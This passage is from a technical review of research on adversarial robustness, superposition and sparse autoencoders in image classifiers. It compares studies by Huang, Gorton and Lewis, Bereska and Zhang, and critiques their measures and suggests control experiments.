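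Shi and colleagues report that adversarial robustness stayed low and roughly flat as this layer was widened. If crowding in the layer were the main weakness, widening it should have made the networks much more robust. Earlier layers may still have been in superposition, or the attacks may have exploited a different weakness. Stevinson and colleagues themselves observe that an attack uses whichever weakness takes the smallest perturbation, so removing one weakness doesn't necessarily make a network safe.

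### The robustness of deep, thin networks

Another objection comes from the shape of robust networks. Narrow layers have fewer dimensions for representing their features. If they therefore have more superposition, and superposition causes vulnerability, then deep, thin networks should be less robust than shallow, wide ones of similar size.

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, found the opposite. They adversarially trained over 1,200 residual networks (networks with shortcuts that skip layers). To compare shapes, they held the amount of computation constant and varied the balance between depth and width. Depth is the number of blocks, and width is a set of factors that multiply the number of units in each stage. They defined the depth share as

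depth share = total depth / (total depth + total width).

Robust accuracy rose as the depth share increased to about 0.7. A common design, WRN-28-10, has 12 blocks and an average width factor of 10, which gives a depth share of 0.29. Huang and colleagues recommend 35 blocks with an average width factor of 5, which takes a similar amount of computation. This thinner network was more robust than a standard one that used eight times as much computation.

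These results are evidence against a simple rule that narrower layers make a network more vulnerable. They are weaker evidence against superposition as a cause of vulnerability, because Huang and colleagues did not measure how many features any layer represents. If a deep network spreads its computation over more layers, each layer may need fewer features. A layer with half the units and half the features would have the same number of features per dimension.

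All the networks were also adversarially trained, which may already have reduced their superposition. The comparison shows which shapes benefit most from adversarial training, not which are most vulnerable after ordinary training. Depth could also help for reasons unrelated to superposition, and this could outweigh any harm from narrower layers.

The trend also reverses beyond a depth share of about 0.7, where robust accuracy fell rapidly. This would be expected if very narrow layers forced features to overlap, but very deep, thin networks may also be harder to train. Huang and colleagues note that earlier studies disagreed about whether depth or width helps, and they found no substantial correlation with robustness when they varied either one alone. A direct test of the overlap explanation would be to estimate the number of features per dimension in thin and wide networks that use the same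 amount of computation, and check whether that number predicts robustness better than network shape does.

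## Sparse autoencoders on robust networks

Counting the features in an image classifier requires finding them, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small model that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries of a large dictionary. Elimadi, whose robust toy models dropped fragile features, suggests using SAEs to check whether real networks do the same. The two main attempts to do this in image classifiers gave conflicting results on whether adversarial training reduces the number of features.

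### How an SAE learns its dictionary

To train an SAE on a convolutional layer, researchers run many images through the finished network and collect the activation vector at each image position. The network's own weights stay fixed. For each vector x, the SAE computes a code z, with one number per dictionary entry, and uses it to rebuild x:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b), x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_D d_D.

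Each entry dᵢ is a direction in activation space, and there are usually several times as many entries as units. Training minimizes the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖². With no other constraint, the SAE could do this by copying each unit. One way to prevent copying is to add a penalty, λ(|z₁| + … + |z_D|), which pushes most of the code to zero. Another, called TopK, keeps the k largest numbers in the code and sets the rest to zero.

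In the earlier example, two units represent dog and stripes at 45 degrees to the unit axes. For an image that contains only one of these features, an SAE needs one active entry if its entries point along the feature directions and two if they copy the units. If most images are like this, sparsity favours the feature directions, and it can still do so if the same two units also represent sky.

Gorton and Lewis use the error at a fixed k as an indirect measure of superposition, because superposition would raise this error in three ways. A layer with more superposition has more features in total, so a dictionary of a given size covers them less well. More features are also active in any one image, so k entries leave more of them out. And if feature directions are crowded together, the SAE tends to mistake one feature for its neighbours or miss weak activations. However, a low error is a sign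 of little superposition only if other causes can be ruled out.

### Reconstruction error in ResNet-18

Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on ResNet-18s that Hadi Salman's group had trained on ImageNet with L2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5, where 0 means ordinary training. They used the outputs of each network's four main stages, gave the SAEs eight times as many dictionary entries as the stage had units, and set k to 8, 16 or 32. At each k, the more robust networks had lower reconstruction error. Gorton and Lewis conclude that adversarial training reduces superposition in real networks, as it does in toy models.

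They first standardized each network's activations with that network's own mean and standard deviation, so smaller activations alone do not explain the robust networks' lower error.

The stage widths that Gorton and Lewis report look wrong. They give 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 units, which are the widths of a ResNet-50, while a standard ResNet-18 has 64, 128, 256 and 512. This could be a slip in the text, or they may have analysed a different architecture from the one they name. The comparison between budgets holds either way, provided all four networks have the same architecture, but the last stage's dictionary would have 4,096 entries if the stage has 512 units and 16,384 if it has 2,048.

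A second experiment measured how many dictionary entries were active on clean and attacked images. The table gives averages over 100,000 images per condition.

| Layer | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| Stage 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Stage 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Stage 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Stage 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 |

In September 2025 Gorton and Lewis corrected their figure of these results because a bug had exaggerated the difference between clean and adversarial images. In the corrected figure, PGD still multiplies the number of active entries in the last stage by 2.8. Gorton and Lewis used both TopK SAEs and SAEs trained with a penalty. These counts must come from the latter, because a TopK SAE with k of at most 32 cannot have 126 active entries.

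Gorton and Lewis interpret the increase in active features as a sign that attacks exploit interference by activating many overlapping features. But an SAE trained on ordinary images may need many entries to approximate any unfamiliar vector, whether or not an attack produced it. Larger activations would also push more entries above zero. FGSM hardly changes the count in the last stage, although one-step attacks can fool a standard ResNet-18 on most images. Gorton and Lewis attribute the difference between FGSM and PGD to PGD being the stronger attack. Comparing only images on which each attack succeeded would show whether a successful attack needs the extra features.

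The counts also provide little evidence about the effect of adversarial training, because Gorton and Lewis report only one set for ResNet-18 and do not specify which budget the network was trained with. In the toy models, attacks activated many extra features in standard networks and few in robust ones. Repeating the count for all four budgets would show whether this also holds for ResNet-18.

### Other explanations for a lower error

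Gorton and Lewis write that they have no hypothesis for what else could lower the error. They add that their theory deserves credit for predicting a surprising result, even if someone later finds another explanation. That is fair, but at least two other explanations are plausible.

An SAE's error could be lower on a robust network because fewer features are active at a time, even if superposition is unchanged. Suppose a layer's features are all at right angles, so there is no superposition, and 40 of them are active at each position with equal strength. An SAE with k = 32 must leave out eight, so it misses 20% of the squared length of the activation vector. If adversarial training reduced the number of active features to 34, the SAE would miss only 6%.

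The error could also be lower because the activations vary in fewer dimensions. Suppose all of a layer's activation vectors lie within a 32-dimensional part of its activation space. An SAE can then use two dictionary entries for each dimension, one for each direction, and reconstruct any vector exactly with at most 32 active entries. It would have no error even if the layer packed 100 features into those 32 dimensions, so a low error doesn't rule out a great deal of superposition.

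Robust image classifiers may well have simpler activations of this kind. They have smoother early filters and more units labelled with colours, and they distinguish the ImageNet classes less accurately. One could test this explanation by measuring how many dimensions account for most of the variance in each network's activations, then comparing reconstruction errors between networks with similar numbers of these dimensions. A standard network with the same accuracy as the robust one would be a useful control here too.

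Even if the lower error reflects less superposition, it doesn't show that individual units are cleaner concept detectors. Rotating a layer's activation space doesn't change the error if the dictionary is rotated the same way, but in Bau and colleagues' AlexNet experiment, a random rotation removed 80% of the unique detectors. An SAE can therefore reconstruct two layers equally well even if they have very different numbers of concept detectors. A low error also doesn't mean that the dictionary entries match human concepts, because training rewards only accurate reconstruction and sparsity. Checking for a match would require labeling the entries, for example by running network dissection on them as if they were units.

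Elimadi trained SAEs on standard and robust copies of the language model GPT-2 Small, and the error was 2.65% lower for the robust copy. The variance of the robust copy's activations was also concentrated in fewer directions. Elimadi takes this as independent confirmation of a simpler representation, but the low-dimensional explanation predicts it too. Elimadi then looked for the smallest set of internal connections, or circuit, that reproduces the model's choice between two names. To recover 70% of the behaviour, the standard copy needed fewer connections (512 compared with 1,000), and for 85% both copies needed about 1,000. The robust copy needed far fewer only at 90% (1,000 compared with 4,000) and 95% (2,000 compared with 16,000). Easier decomposition therefore did not always mean a smaller circuit, so it matters to keep these properties apart. The attacks in this study changed word vectors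 instead of pixels, so the results are only indirect evidence about image classifiers.

### When adversarial training adds features

Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training can increase the number of features. They also train an SAE, using the penalty and four times as many entries as units, but they measure how evenly the network uses the dictionary instead of how large the error is. Let pᵢ be entry i's share of the total activation of all entries, summed over images and positions. The number of effective features is

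F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

F is 4 when four entries have equal shares, but 1.18 when one has 97% and the other three have 1% each. Dividing F by the number of units gives the number of effective features per unit, and a value above 1 indicates superposition. In 100 toy models, the values calculated from SAEs correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated from the models' weights.

Bereska and colleagues then trained networks of various sizes against PGD on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and the CIFAR-10 photographs. They found that the effect depended on how hard the task was for a network of that size:

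- **Number of classes.** With two classes, the number of effective features rose to as much as twice its original value. With ten classes, it fell by up to 60%.
- **Width.** Networks with one hidden layer of 8 units lost features on every task. Those with 512 units gained features, even with ten classes.
- **Difficulty of the images.** Adversarial training reduced the number of features more for pictures of clothing than for digits, which are easier to classify.

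Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network becomes robust by adding features if it has spare capacity, and has to give up features if it doesn't. Not all their results fit this account. With three classes, mild adversarial training raised the number of features, but stronger training lowered it below the starting point. They have no explanation for this.

In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced the number of effective features by up to half in the early layers, changed it little in the middle layers, and increased it up to fourfold in the late layers. In a version a quarter as wide, the increase in the late layers disappeared.

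A fourfold gain in F does not necessarily mean more superposition. F cannot exceed the number of dictionary entries, which is four times the number of units. So a layer in which F quadrupled must have started with at most one effective feature per unit, which by this measure means it was not in superposition. It probably started well below one, because starting at one would require the robust network to use every dictionary entry equally. At least some of the new features may have used spare capacity in the layer.

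The disagreement with Gorton and Lewis could come from the tasks. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a ResNet-18 has much less spare capacity there than on CIFAR-10, and the account of Bereska and colleagues would predict a loss of features. The disagreement could also come from the measures. For example, a standard layer might use 100 features equally often, with 40 active at each position, while a robust layer uses 400 equally often, with 20 active. An SAE with k = 32 could then reconstruct the robust layer more accurately, even though that layer has four times as many effective features. Applying both measures to the same networks would show which explanation is right.

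The number of effective features also depends on the SAE. If the penalty weight λ is small, a larger dictionary splits one feature into several entries and the count keeps growing. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing only networks analysed with identical settings. Even this may not be enough, because doubling all of a layer's activations has the same effect as halving λ. If adversarial training changes the typical size of activations, the same λ enforces sparsity more strongly in one network than in the other.

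These results complicate the idea that robust networks look cleaner because they have fewer features. Bereska and colleagues point out that this explanation requires adversarial training to reduce the number of features in every case. They suggest that it may instead replace features that people cannot interpret with richer ones that they can, or that only networks short of capacity become easier to interpret. Most of the images synthesized by Engstrom and colleagues came from the last layer before the output of a ResNet-50 trained on nine broad classes. One would expect adversarial training to add features to a large network with such an easy task. If it did, the images became clearer while the number of features grew, but nobody has measured this in those networks.

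### Whether monosemantic features make a network robust

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, asked the reverse question of whether a vision model becomes more robust if its features are more monosemantic. They trained ResNet-18s by contrastive learning, which uses no class labels and instead trains a network to produce similar output vectors for two altered copies of the same image and different vectors for different images. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its output.

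They compared the ordinary output with two alternatives. One passes the output through a TopK SAE. The other, non-negative contrastive learning, applies a ReLU to the output during the original training, which makes many of its values zero.

To measure monosemanticity, they took the images that activate each output dimension and calculated the share that belong to the most common class. On 100 ImageNet classes, this share averaged 1.0% for the ordinary output, 7.2% with the SAE and 12.3% with non-negative training. If the classes are equally common, 1% is the lowest possible score. Even with non-negative training, the dimensions are monosemantic only in a relative sense, because on average about 88% of the images that activate a dimension come from other classes. Like the consistency score of Dong and colleagues, this measure gives low scores to clean features that many classes share.

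The table shows the accuracy of the linear classifiers, in per cent, on the same 100 classes.

| Test | Ordinary | With SAE | Non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images and labels | 66.8 | 66.1 | 66.8 |
| 90% label noise in training | 34.5 | 45.7 | 48.1 |
| Strongest Gaussian noise on images | 28.9 | 30.7 | 33.3 |
| Strongest uniform noise on images | 60.7 | 61.1 | 61.9 |
| Sketches | 23.5 | 24.4 | 25.2 |
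| Stylized images | 16.5 | 17.2 | 18.7 |
| Other corruptions | 31.7 | 32.5 | 33.6 |

The large gains are in tests of label noise, where a classifier has to learn from bad labels. The gains on altered images are between 0.4 and 4.4 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned whole networks on a tenth of the training images, and accuracy was 52.9% when they kept the outputs non-negative and 49.2% when they did not.

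None of these tests uses an adversarial attack, and resistance to random noise is weak evidence of resistance to attacks.

The gains may also come from sparsity rather than monosemanticity. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe an SAE with 2,048 dictionary entries, 256 of them active at a time, for 2,048 output dimensions. A classifier with fewer active inputs may be less able to memorize wrong labels, whatever those inputs represent. A useful control would be an equally sparse output whose dimensions are random mixtures of features. The SAE's dictionary is also too small to give every feature its own entry if there are more features than dimensions.

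Zhang and colleagues support their results with a calculation on two features, x₁ and x₂, where the correct class depends on which is larger. They compare a monosemantic output, x₁, with a polysemantic one, x₁ − x₂, using the score

J = Δμ / (σ₀σ₁).

Here Δμ is the distance between the two classes' average outputs, and σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations within each class. The polysemantic output has a higher J than the monosemantic one when the labels are correct, but a lower J once a quarter of the labels are wrong.

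This result depends on the units of measurement, because doubling an output halves its J even though a linear classifier could use the doubled output equally well. Squaring Δμ removes the dependence on scale, and x₁ − x₂ then keeps the higher score at every level of label noise below one half, as expected, because its sign gives the correct class. The calculation is therefore not good evidence that monosemantic features are more robust, and that claim depends on the experiments.

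Running PGD against all three versions would directly test the link to adversarial robustness. The SAE version might gain little robustness, because the SAE comes after an unchanged ResNet-18, whose weaknesses an attack could still exploit.
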